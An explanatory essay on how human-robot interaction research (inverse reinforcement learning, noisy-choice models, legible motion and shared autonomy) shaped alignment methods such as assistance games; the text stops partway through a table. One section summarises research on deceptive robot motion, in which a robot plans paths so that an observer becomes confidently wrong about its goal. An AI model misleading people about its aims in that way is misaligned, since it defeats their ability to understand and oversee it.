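# How human-robot interaction research fed preference learning and reward inference in AI alignment

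## How a robot infers goals from what people do

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study and design of how people and robots act together. In much of this research, the robot has to act on incomplete information. For example, a person sitting at a table beside a robot arm might reach toward two cups. The arm's software has to infer which cup the person wants from the movement of their hand alone. It also has to choose the arm's own movement before the hand arrives, whether to pass the cup or to keep out of the way.

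AI alignment researchers try to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. They face the same gap between a person who knows the goal and a machine that has to work it out. They train language models on people's judgments of the models' outputs, and some propose machines that stay unsure about what people want and act accordingly. Both ideas closely resemble work in robotics. This suggests that human-robot interaction (HRI) research produced ideas that alignment research now uses, without aiming to address catastrophic risk, the danger that AI systems kill people on a vast scale or permanently take control away from them. Testing this claim requires tracing dates, citations and authors for each method. The inference problem at the table comes first because nearly every later method reuses its mathematics, most of which did not originate in HRI.

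### The table as a decision problem

The usual model for a series of choices is the Markov decision process (MDP). At the table, its states are the possible positions of the hand, the arm and the cups. Its actions are the small movements available at each moment, and its transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads to a particular next state, since a grip can slip. An MDP also has a reward function, which scores behaviour, and usually a discount factor, which makes later reward count for slightly less. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one reach. Roboticists often flip the sign of the reward function and call it a cost function. Kevin Murphy notes in *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques* that maximising reward in AI is the same as minimising cost in control theory, and that engineers use "controller" for what AI researchers call an agent.

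A hand can be in too many positions to score each one separately, so researchers score features, which are measured properties of what happens. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) defines the reward as a weighted sum of features. For a car, these might record whether it has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. For the reach, they might be the hand's height above the table, its distance from each cup, and its distance from a laptop that a spill could damage. Only a few weights are then unknown. Adding up each feature along a trajectory and applying the weights gives the score of the whole reach.

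Once the reward is known, finding the best behaviour is a well-understood problem, though solving it often takes a lot of computation. The standard method, dynamic programming, works backwards. The value of a state is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the expected value of the next state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of Stanford courses, lists a known cost or reward function among the requirements of the method's standard form. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. An arm with seven joints, each divided into ten positions, has ten million states, not counting those of the hand or the cups.

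The arm at the table doesn't know its reward, because its cameras show where the hand is but not which cup the person wants. This case can be modeled as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden and the agent acts on a probability distribution over the hidden part, called its belief. In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman credit the approach to operations research, from which AI researchers adopted it.

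*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, applies the model to a person steering a robot toward one of several objects. Each possible goal defines its own MDP for the person. The system's state combines the robot's position with the person's goal, which stays fixed while the robot moves. The person's joystick input is the observation. In the table example, the observation is the reach, and the belief might start at one half for each cup. An arm that kept only its best guess would treat beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 alike.

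### Many rewards fit one reach

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas planning derives behaviour from a reward function. Control engineers call the same problem inverse optimal control. Awkwardly, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Suppose the person at the table picks up a red cup on the left. A reward for red cups explains the choice, but so does a reward for the left side of the table, the nearest cup, or whatever is furthest from the laptop. Doubling all the rewards changes no choice, and a reward function that gives zero to everything makes every reach optimal.

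Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), call this problem degeneracy, meaning that the observed behaviour is optimal for a large set of reward functions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that the problem remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. If a person takes the red cup on the left a thousand times, an observer still can't tell whether they are choosing it for its colour or its position. Swapping the cups could separate the two explanations.

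How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Any of the surviving explanations will do if the arm only has to predict the next reach at this table, but if it has to lay a different table tomorrow, what it does will depend on which explanation it uses. Economists call this difficulty the identification problem, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares how economics and IRL research treat it. An economist who infers Danish car buyers' preferences to predict the effect of a new tax needs preferences that hold under conditions nobody has yet observed. Researchers who use IRL mostly want to train a machine from expert demonstrations, and sometimes don't need the inferred reward to hold under new conditions.

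### From control theory to taxi drivers

Engineers worked on this problem decades before AI researchers did. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963), written at the RAND Corporation, Bellman and Kalaba started from an optimal policy and a system's constraints and asked which criterion would lead to that policy. They solved some simple cases. In a 1964 paper, Rudolf Kalman proved a much more precise result for linear systems with constant coefficients, a single control variable and fully measured states. Under some further technical conditions, a control law for such a system is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if feedback reduces the effect of variations in the system's components.

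Kalman studied control laws in general. A year later, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) used his method to study people in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA. They asked what criterion a human operator is optimising when tracking a target, if the operator performs optimally. They applied the calculation to published mathematical models of human operators. The results were inconclusive, though some trends fitted the idea that operators optimise something. They kept Kalman's restrictions because, they wrote, any control system may count as optimal, even an unstable one, if the choice of loss function is free.

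They worked backwards for a practical reason. Designers who had to write down a performance index kept trying different ones until the resulting system looked good, so the real standard was their own judgment. Abbeel and Ng made nearly the same complaint about reward functions 39 years later.

Russell's 1998 paper introduced the problem of inferring goals from behaviour to AI as a question about reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. In 2000 Ng and Russell supplied algorithms that characterised the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, then used a heuristic to choose the reward that separates the observed policy most widely from other policies. For small problems this reduces to linear programming. They intended the algorithms for learning a skill from an expert and for finding out what a natural system optimises.

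Robots enter with Abbeel and Ng, at least as a motive. Their experience of applying reinforcement learning to several robots, and their conversations with engineers in industry, had persuaded them that writing the reward by hand was a serious barrier. They could drive competently, they noted, and still did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. Their algorithm gets round the difficulty by a loop:

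1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations, meaning the discounted total of each feature over the expert's trajectories, on average.
2. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
4. If that margin is below a small tolerance, stop. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 3.

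The guarantee follows from the linear reward, under which a policy's value is the weights multiplied by its feature expectations. If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, the values of their policies differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length one or less, including the unknown true one. After the loop ends, a suitable random mixture of the collected policies gets that close. Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm may not recover the expert's reward, but the learner can still perform about as well as the expert. This avoids the degeneracy problem for imitation. It is less useful for learning what the person wants, because the match holds in the environment of the demonstrations and the recovered weights may mislead in another.

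Maximum margin planning, which Nathan Ratliff, J. Andrew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich published in 2006, also looks for a reward that scores the demonstration above the alternatives, and requires a larger margin over behaviour that differs more from it. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) object that the method works poorly when no single reward makes the demonstration both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Ordinary human sloppiness can cause this, as when a person's hand wobbles on its way to a cup and the reward has no feature for wobbling.

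Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir dealt with imperfect behaviour differently in 2007. Their Bayesian IRL assigns a prior probability to every candidate reward and assumes that the demonstrator is more likely to choose better actions but may choose worse ones. Each observed action then updates the probabilities of the rewards. The method does not have to select a single reward, so it can leave probability on both of two rewards that the evidence cannot distinguish.

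Ziebart and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon, also modelled noise, but over whole paths rather than single actions. They required only that the model reproduce the demonstrators' average feature counts. Many distributions over paths do that, and they chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the counts imply. In a deterministic world, the probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its reward. Fitting the reward weights is simple in principle. If the demonstrators drive more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up, and the process stops when predicted and observed counts agree. Predicting the counts takes the most computation, but a backward and a forward pass through the state space avoid the need to enumerate every path.

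Models of noisy actions and models of noisy paths make different predictions. For example, there might be three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first turn. A model of noisy actions splits probability equally at the first junction and again at the second, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum entropy model, which treats whole paths as noisy, gives each route a third.

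The test was on roads. The researchers collected GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, more than 100,000 miles in all, and modelled the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 states. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of each road type and numbers of left turns. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, they predicted the rest from origin and destination:

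| Model | Average share of route distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy actions | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum entropy model's lead was statistically significant, but it beat the noisy-action model by only one to three percentage points. Its larger advantage may be that it can also run when the destination is unknown, because it assigns a probability to every path. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), from the same group, used the model to infer a driver's destination from a partly travelled route, which is the same problem as in the two-cups example but across a whole city.

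A later version of the method, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), handles chance outcomes more carefully. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls it the most popular formulation of IRL. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is also about routes. It is a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, and it improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

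These methods came from several fields. Kalman's work is control theory, while Russell's 1998 paper, the 2000 algorithms and Bayesian IRL are general AI. Abbeel and Ng published at a machine learning conference, though robots were part of their motivation. Maximum margin planning and maximum entropy IRL have the best claim to come from robotics, because Bagnell, of the Robotics Institute, co-wrote both papers, although the subjects of the second were taxi drivers. None of this work is HRI in the strict sense, because none of the studies has a robot acting beside the person whose reward it is inferring. HRI researchers such as Javdani and his co-authors applied these methods in that setting.

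Alignment researchers also drew directly on this earlier work. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites most of the papers above in its review of IRL. The paper proposed assistance games, in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows. Russell co-wrote it and had also helped develop the 2000 algorithms. Alignment's use of IRL is therefore poor evidence that its ideas came from HRI. Any influence from HRI has to be in what HRI researchers added to the method.

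### Noisy choices and the Bayesian update

The noise model that Bayesian and maximum entropy IRL share usually goes by the name Boltzmann-rational. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, state it for any kind of choice. A person picks an option *c* from a set of options, and each option corresponds to some robot behaviour with a reward *r*(*c*). Then

P(*c* | *r*) = exp(β · *r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β · *r*(*c*′)),

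where the sum runs over all the options *c*′ in the set. The constant β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 every option is equally likely. As β grows, the probability piles up on the best option, and in the limit each choice becomes a hard constraint: the reward of the chosen option must be at least as high as the reward of every other. That limit is the older IRL, in which the demonstrator makes no mistakes.

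Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by assuming a person who settles for good enough. If we fix how far the person's choices fall short of the best reward on average, and assume nothing else, the maximum entropy distribution has this form, with a larger shortfall giving a smaller β. Economists reached the same formula from different assumptions, through Daniel McFadden's work of 1973 and John Rust's of 1987. In their version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the decision maker can be perfectly optimal, and the choices look random because the decision maker sees things that the observer does not. In the table example, an odd reach may be clumsy, or the person may have noticed a crack in the nearer cup. The formula is the same in both cases, but the robot might correct a clumsy reach, whereas it ought to defer to somebody who has seen the crack.

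With a model of choice in hand, Bayes' rule does the rest. The new belief in a reward function is proportional to the old belief multiplied by the probability that a person with that reward would have done what this person just did:

P(*r* | *c*) ∝ P(*c* | *r*) · P(*r*).

Take the two cups, A and B, with a belief of one half in each. The hand has moved partway across the table. For each cup, compute the detour: the cost of the movement so far, plus the cost of getting from here to the cup, minus the cost of going straight there from the start. Suppose the movement is no detour at all for A and a detour of cost 2 for B. If the normalising sums are equal for the two cups, the likelihoods stand in the ratio 1 to exp(−2β), and the belief in A becomes

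P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β)).

This probability is 0.88 at β = 1 and 0.73 at β = 0.5, because the same reach is weaker evidence when a person's movements are a less reliable guide to their goal. If the hand carries on and the total detour for B reaches 4, the probabilities rise to 0.98 and 0.88, so halving β doubles the detour the robot needs to become equally sure.

The result also depends on the prior. If the person has taken cup B on nine mornings out of ten and the robot starts with a belief of 0.9 in B, the original reach at β = 1 raises the belief in A only from 0.1 to 0.45. The value of β and the set of options affect the inference too, and the designer normally has to supply both. Real people err in patterns that a single constant cannot describe.

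Most of the methods that HRI and alignment researchers built on this update differ in what they count as evidence and in who reasons about whom. Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of behavior as evidence by modeling each as a choice from a set of options. A demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown, a comparison is a choice between the two trajectories on offer, a push on the arm is a choice among possible pushes, and switching the robot off is a choice over leaving it on. The example above covers only the arm's inferences about the person, but the person is also watching the arm and guessing which cup it is about to move toward. A robot can plan its movements with that guess in mind.

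## Legible robot motion

A robot arm that reaches straight for one of two cups takes an efficient path, but if the cups are close together, a person across the table may not know until late in the movement which one it is reaching for. Conventional motion planning doesn't address this problem, because a planner only has to find a path that reaches the goal and avoids collisions. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that legibility and predictability are different properties and often conflict. Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, while legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Earlier roboticists who considered the observer had tended to assume that predictable motion would also make the robot's intention clear.

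Predictability depends on inferring a robot's motion from its goal, and legibility on inferring its goal from its motion. The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely had already described both inferences in people. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, explain the difference through handwriting, which is what the word "legible" usually describes. People write a diary in their everyday handwriting, which takes little effort and is what a friend who opened the diary would expect to see. They write more carefully when somebody else has to read the result.

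A direct reach can be both predictable and legible when the cups are far apart. If they are close together, a direct reach starts out nearly the same for either cup, so it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects but tells one who doesn't very little. Swinging the arm out to the right on the way to the right-hand cup reveals the goal early, but surprises anyone who already knew it.

### From cost to belief

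To turn this into something a robot can compute, Dragan and Srinivasa describe the observer's expectations with a cost function *C*, which is lower for motion that the observer would consider more efficient. They rely on evidence from psychology that people expect agents, including robots, to pursue goals efficiently. The most predictable path ξ from a start S to a goal G is then the cheapest one:

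predictable path = argmin *C*(ξ), over all paths ξ from S to G.

In the basic examples, *C* is half the squared speed, added up over the movement. For a point moving across a plane without obstacles, a straight line has the lowest *C*.

Legibility depends on what the observer believes partway through. Suppose the hand has moved from S to an intermediate position Q. The robot can estimate the observer's belief in each goal as follows:

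1. Apply Bayes' rule, as before. This requires the probability of seeing the partial path if G is the goal.
2. That probability is the share of all paths from S to G that begin with the observed piece. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, each path counts in proportion to exp(−*C*).
3. Every path in that share has the same first piece, which contributes a factor exp(−*C*(S→Q)). What remains is a sum over all the ways to continue from Q to G, divided by a sum over all the ways to go from S to G.
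4. Those sums are hard to compute. If the cost is roughly quadratic, each is close to a constant times the term for its cheapest path, and the constants cancel.

Writing V<sub>G</sub>(Q) for the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, the result is

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−*C*(S→Q) − V<sub>G</sub>(Q)) / exp(−V<sub>G</sub>(S)).

The exponents combine into the negative of an excess cost. This is the cost of the detour, as in the earlier two-cup calculation, except that now the robot makes the detour and the person infers its goal.

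For two goals with equal priors, the belief in the true goal depends only on the difference between the two excess costs:

| Path so far | Excess cost for the true goal | Excess cost for the other goal | Belief in the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 1 | 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73 |
| Exaggerated | 0.5 | 4 | 1 / (1 + exp(−3.5)) = 0.97 |

The exaggerated path looks slightly less efficient as a route to the true goal and much less efficient as a route to the other goal. It adds 0.5 to the robot's cost function but makes the observer much more confident that the robot is heading for the true goal.

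A path that becomes clear only at the last moment is of little use to a collaborator, so the legibility score averages the belief in the true goal G\* over the whole movement and gives early moments more weight:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G\* | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*.

One choice of weight is *f*(*t*) = T − *t*, where T is the duration. If the belief is measured one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the motion, the weights are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. A direct path with beliefs of 0.60, 0.73 and 0.95 then scores 0.70. An exaggerated path with beliefs of 0.80, 0.97 and 0.99 scores 0.89, and most of its advantage comes from the first measurement.

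The planner starts with the predictable path, works out how small shifts along it would change the score, moves the whole path slightly to improve the score, and repeats. For a goal on the right, the path bends further to the right. Animators have long used exaggeration to make characters' actions readable, and other roboticists had programmed animation principles into their robots. In the 2015 doctoral thesis *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan stresses that the exaggeration here came out of the optimisation and that nobody had coded it as a strategy.

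The most legible path also depends on the scene. Goals that are closer together call for more exaggeration. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is direct, since a bend either way would suggest a neighbour. An obstacle can make legible motion less comfortable for an observer. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the legible path passes much closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect, because that side separates the two goals better.

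### Too much exaggeration

With two goals and the squared-speed cost, pushing the path further from the wrong goal always raises the score, however strange the movement becomes. The formula compares the goals only with each other, so a path with excess costs of 100 for the true goal and 110 for the other gives a belief of more than 0.999 in the true goal, even though the path makes no sense as a reach for either. A real observer might decide that the robot is broken or is doing something else.

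Dragan and Srinivasa therefore put an upper limit on *C*. They call the paths below the limit a trust region because they trust the model of the observer only for those paths. They acknowledge that the limit keeps the planner away from the model's worst errors without correcting the model. The designer still has to find the right value for the limit.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested different cost limits with a simulated point robot and seven paths, from the direct one to one with a limit of 320. Each viewer watched a slowed-down video of one path and stopped it when they thought they knew the robot's goal. Earlier correct answers scored higher. Across the 297 responses analyzed, every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the direct path, and average legibility peaked at a limit of 40. Contrary to their prediction, it did not fall significantly at higher limits.

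The distribution of scores suggested a reason. With very loose limits, viewers either guessed almost at once or waited until the end, so the measure could miss confusion in the middle. A follow-up with 90 people showed the first half of a path and asked for a guess and a confidence rating. Confidence was higher at a limit of 40 than at 320, and viewers at 320 were much more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, summarise the result as a significant loss of confidence outside the trust region. That is fair for the follow-up, but the larger experiment did not show that viewers became worse at identifying the goal. (The 2014 article prints p = 0.45 for the comparison of confidence, apparently a misprint for 0.045, given the test statistic beside it.)

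### Do people read the motion as intended?

In an earlier experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction between predictable and legible motion with 432 people recruited online, using a point robot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human. Some participants imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated on a seven-point scale how well a video matched it. Others stopped a video as soon as they knew the goal. Paths meant to be predictable were rated 0.8 points higher for matching expectations. Paths meant to be legible averaged 6.75 on a combined measure of speed and accuracy, against 5.73 for the predictable ones and 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences between the two kinds of path were significant, but each accounted for only about 2% of the variation in responses.

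HERB was the exception on predictability, as its supposedly predictable path matched expectations no better than its legible one. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, each gave a different reason for the path they imagined. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. The formulas require the cost function the observer has in mind, and different observers may have different ones for an unfamiliar machine.

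Videos also can't show whether legible motion helps people work with robots, which is the reason for wanting it. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with predictable motion, legible motion and functional motion, the last of which came from a standard planner that didn't account for an observer.

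In the order that served as the main test, two cups stood close together. Legible motion cut the time participants took to identify the correct cup by 33% compared with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it. The total time for the order did not differ significantly, partly because some participants identified the cup early and then looked back to check. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible robot. Functional motion did worst, though the researchers deliberately chose the least legible of several functional paths. When the cups stood far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

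Participants also tended to describe the legible motion as natural or direct, and rated it at least as predictable as the straight reach. In an online follow-up, 16 people who did not need to infer a goal chose the straight reach about 70% of the time as the motion that matched their expectations. People who find a motion helpful seem to persuade themselves that they would have expected it.

### Straight motions that work as well

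The case for exaggeration was weaker in a different scene. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues seated 30 people near a Baxter robot with 15 cups in a row, ten of them possible targets. Each participant watched 150 movements of five types and turned a pointer towards the cup they thought the arm was reaching for. Participants settled on the right cup soonest when the robot's hand moved in a straight line and pointed at the target throughout. An exaggerated curve with the hand pointing at the target came second. A straight line with the hand pointing down did worse than either, so the hand's orientation accounted for much of the benefit.

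Zhao and colleagues suspect that a curve is more confusing among many targets, where a bend away from one cup can look like a reach for the next. This fits the formula, which gives a direct path to the middle of three objects. They also designed their curves by hand, so their result is stronger evidence against exaggeration as a rule of thumb than against the optimisation.

*Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (Bodden, Rakita and colleagues, 2016) compared several published methods and found that their relative performance depended on the robot arm's design and the measure of success. *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues, 2018) reports that in some cases in those experiments, simple, straight motions were as expressive as exaggerated ones.

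Kebüde and colleagues also studied how people signal which object they are reaching for. They asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles, both without an attentive observer and while trying to show an observer which bottle they meant, with the order varied. When signaling, people slowed down, from 650 to 750 milliseconds on average, and often changed their grip, but the researchers saw little exaggeration except when one bottle partly blocked the other. They then gave these cues to a simulated arm and showed videos of it to 30 viewers. On a scale where lower scores mean faster and more accurate guesses, exaggeration with a changed grip scored 0.493, motion without any cues scored 0.533, and exaggeration alone scored 0.629. The videos' single viewpoint and poor sense of depth may have put the exaggerated paths at a disadvantage.

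The basic formula assumes an observer who sees the arm's exact position. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, by Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, instead plans for an observer who watches from a particular place. *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, by Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), confirmed that the viewing angle changes how well people guess. It also compared ten published legibility scores for hand-designed paths with people's guesses. In a test with 640 viewers and eight paths, most of the scores agreed only moderately with the guesses. In a second test, with 102 viewers and two paths, Dragan and Srinivasa's score wrongly rated the straight path as more legible, though one misranked pair is weak evidence against the score.

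Clutter makes it harder for people to guess which object a robot is reaching for. In *Through the Clutter* (2024), Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues had 40 people watch real Baxter robots reach among five evenly spaced objects or 20 crowded ones. Guesses were much less accurate in the crowded scene with both an established legible planner and the team's new one, although the new planner did better than the established one there. Many participants recommended straight-line motions, which the study had not tested. The researchers suggested that methods rejected in tidy scenes might be worth testing again in cluttered ones.

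All of these experiments measure how soon or how accurately people identify a goal, so the results don't challenge the definition of legibility. They do undermine the idea that a robot can be legible by exaggerating its motion. Which motions are legible depends on the observer's position, the other objects in view and the shape of the hand, and the original model leaves out much of this.

### The same formula for deception and teaching

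A robot that can predict what an observer will believe can also try to mislead the observer. In *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014) began with how people would deceive, built a model that lets a robot conceal its goal, and studied how people responded. Dragan's thesis presents deception as a generalisation of legibility. In the simplest form of deception, the robot lowers the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal instead of raising it. In the two-goal example, if a path has an excess cost of 0.5 for the wrong goal and 4 for the true one, the observer assigns the true goal a probability of only 0.03. An observer who uses the formula and assumes the robot is honest will be confidently wrong. The modest stated uses were conveying intentionality and making games against robots more engaging.

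Legible motion entered alignment research mainly through assistance games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Dragan and Srinivasa's 2013 work in their review of optimal teaching, and Dragan is a co-author of their paper. They call their approximate solution "analogous" to that work because it also selects actions that help an observer infer the right answer. But in legible motion the robot chooses actions that help a person infer its goal, whereas in an assistance game the person may choose actions that help the robot infer the reward.

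This is good evidence that the two fields are connected, by citation and through a shared author, but weaker evidence that the assistance game came from legibility. The same passage also cites work on choosing sentences that best convey a meaning, and the review covers a 2012 method by Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes for choosing demonstrations that teach a reward function to an IRL learner. The inference behind legible motion had also come to robotics from elsewhere, and Dragan and Srinivasa credit the psychology of action interpretation and the maximum entropy work of Ziebart and colleagues. Their addition was to make the observer's inference the quantity that a motion planner optimises.

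*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017), which Dragan also co-authored, extended the idea from a single goal to a whole reward function. It used a simulated self-driving car whose reward weighed distance from other cars against features such as acceleration and progress towards its goal. A cautious car and an aggressive one may drive identically on an empty road, but how a car merges in front of another reveals much more about its reward. The researchers' program therefore searched 21,216 traffic situations for those in which the car's best behaviour would most increase a viewer's belief in its true reward weights.

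The difficult part was modelling the viewer. A perfect IRL learner rules out every reward under which the observed behaviour is even slightly suboptimal, so one example was enough to teach it. Huang and colleagues expected people to be less exact, so they compared several models of approximate inference. Participants saw examples of the car's driving, then picked out its behaviour in new situations and rated their confidence. The most successful model assumed that viewers keep a candidate reward if its best trajectory is close to the one they saw. In an experiment with usable data from 161 participants, viewers who saw examples chosen with this model did significantly better than those who saw examples chosen for a perfect learner.

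Even so, examples chosen this way did not significantly outperform examples from random situations. People who had seen the car merge only in front of others tended to assume that it always would. When the chosen examples also covered each of the car's strategies, their advantage over random examples was barely significant (p = 0.049). People seem to generalise from a robot's behaviour in ways that IRL alone does not capture.

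The 2013 papers on legible motion aim for seamless collaboration between people and robots. Huang and colleagues later gave broader reasons for their work, which were human-robot interaction in the short term and AI systems that are trustworthy and beneficial to people in the long term.

Language model researchers also use the word "legibility", usually for written solutions or reasoning that a person or another program can follow and check. Both kinds of legibility help an observer understand what a machine is doing, but a readable proof need not reveal a goal, which a robot's reach can do without giving any reasons. The shared word is weak evidence that the robotics work influenced the language model work, because roboticists borrowed it from writing and language model researchers could have done the same.

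## Shared autonomy when the user's goal is unknown

A person who steers a robot arm with a joystick knows which object they want, but the arm's software has to infer it from the steering. Steering is hard because a joystick often has fewer axes than the arm has joints, the operator can't feel what the robot's hand touches, and the arm may not bend where a human arm does. Operators keep correcting, stopping, restarting and bumping into things. *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) traces attempts at robot assistance back to 1963 and the remote handling of radioactive material.

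Shared autonomy combines the user's input with the robot's own assistance. It matters to people who rely on a robot arm to open a fridge or pick up a cup. *SARI* (2022), a paper on robots that learn to help with repeated tasks, cites surveys in which disabled adults who operate assistive robots preferred shared autonomy to both full automation and full manual control. Unwanted help is annoying, though, and Dragan and colleagues give the example of Clippy, the Microsoft Office assistant that offered help in every situation.

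### Predicting one goal and blending

The older method has two stages. The robot predicts the user's goal, then mixes its own command for reaching that goal, *P*, with the user's command, *U*:

robot's action = (1 − α) · *U* + α · *P*.

At α = 0 the user has manual control, and at α = 1 the robot is fully autonomous. In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa called this policy blending and pointed out that many earlier systems were special cases of it. For example, if a robot takes over once its hand is close to an object, α jumps from 0 to 1. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), they based the prediction stage on inverse reinforcement learning and concluded that α should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user.

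The 2012 experiment measured confidence as max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*), where *d* is the distance to the predicted target and *D* is a cutoff. With a cutoff of 40 cm, confidence is zero until the hand comes within 40 cm of the target, and reaches 0.75 at 10 cm. A timid version raised α with confidence up to a cap, so the user never lost control completely. An aggressive version took control as soon as confidence passed a threshold.

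Eight students used both the timid and the aggressive version to make HERB, the robot from the legibility experiments, grasp the farther of two objects. HERB followed the movements of their arms. In half of the tasks the researchers told the robot which object was the right one. In the other half it predicted whichever object was closest, which was wrong until the user had moved far enough towards the other one against the robot's help. The average task took about 28 seconds, and tasks with a wrong prediction took 30.1 seconds longer than tasks with a right one. On hard tasks with a right prediction, every user was faster with aggressive help and preferred it. When the prediction was wrong, users clearly preferred timid help. On easy tasks with a right prediction, opinions split, and some users preferred timid help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

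Users also complained that they couldn't tell from the robot's motion whether it had the right object. A more legible robot might have been easier to correct.

Blending has two weaknesses that better prediction alone would not remove. The robot tends to become confident late in the reach, especially when there are many objects, so it gives little help while the goal is unclear. Averaging two sensible commands can also produce a bad one. If the user steers left around a box while the robot plans to go right, the blended command may steer the robot into the box. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to train a blending rule that gives the person more control at such points, where the robot has several options.

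### Helping with every goal at once

Javdani and colleagues dropped the requirement to settle on one goal. With the goal as the hidden part of their POMDP, the system repeats the following steps many times during a single reach:

1. For each object, compute how likely the user's latest joystick input would be if that object were the goal, and update the belief.
2. For each movement the robot could make, estimate the remaining cost for every possible goal, and average these costs using the belief as weights.
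3. Move so as to reduce the average cost, then read the next input.

Step 1 uses the maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues. If the robot's hand is at *x* and the goal is *g*, the probability of input *u* is

P(*u* | *x*, *g*) = exp(V<sub>g</sub>(*x*) − Q<sub>g</sub>(*x*, *u*)).

Here Q<sub>g</sub>(*x*, *u*) is the cost of giving input *u* and then continuing to the goal, and V<sub>g</sub>(*x*) is a soft minimum of that cost over all possible inputs. An input that wastes effort in reaching a goal is therefore unlikely if the user has that goal.

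Step 2 is an approximation, because finding the best action in a POMDP is generally intractable. Roboticists call it hindsight optimization or QMDP, and it comes from a 1995 paper by Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling. The value of robot action *a* under belief *b* is

Q(*b*, *a*, *u*) = Σ *b*(*g*) · Q<sub>g</sub>(*x*, *a*, *u*),

where the sum runs over the goals and each Q<sub>g</sub> is now the robot's cost if *g* were known to be the goal. This cost includes the squared difference between the robot's movement and the user's command, so overriding the user has a price. In their experiments Javdani and colleagues computed the remaining cost as if the user would let go and the robot would finish the task alone, which spared them from having to predict the user's later inputs.

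Suppose three objects are on the table, and the robot can move its hand forward or left. The gains below are reductions in the remaining cost.

| Goal | Belief | Gain from moving forward | Gain from moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen | 0.40 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Block | 0.35 | 1 | −0.8 |
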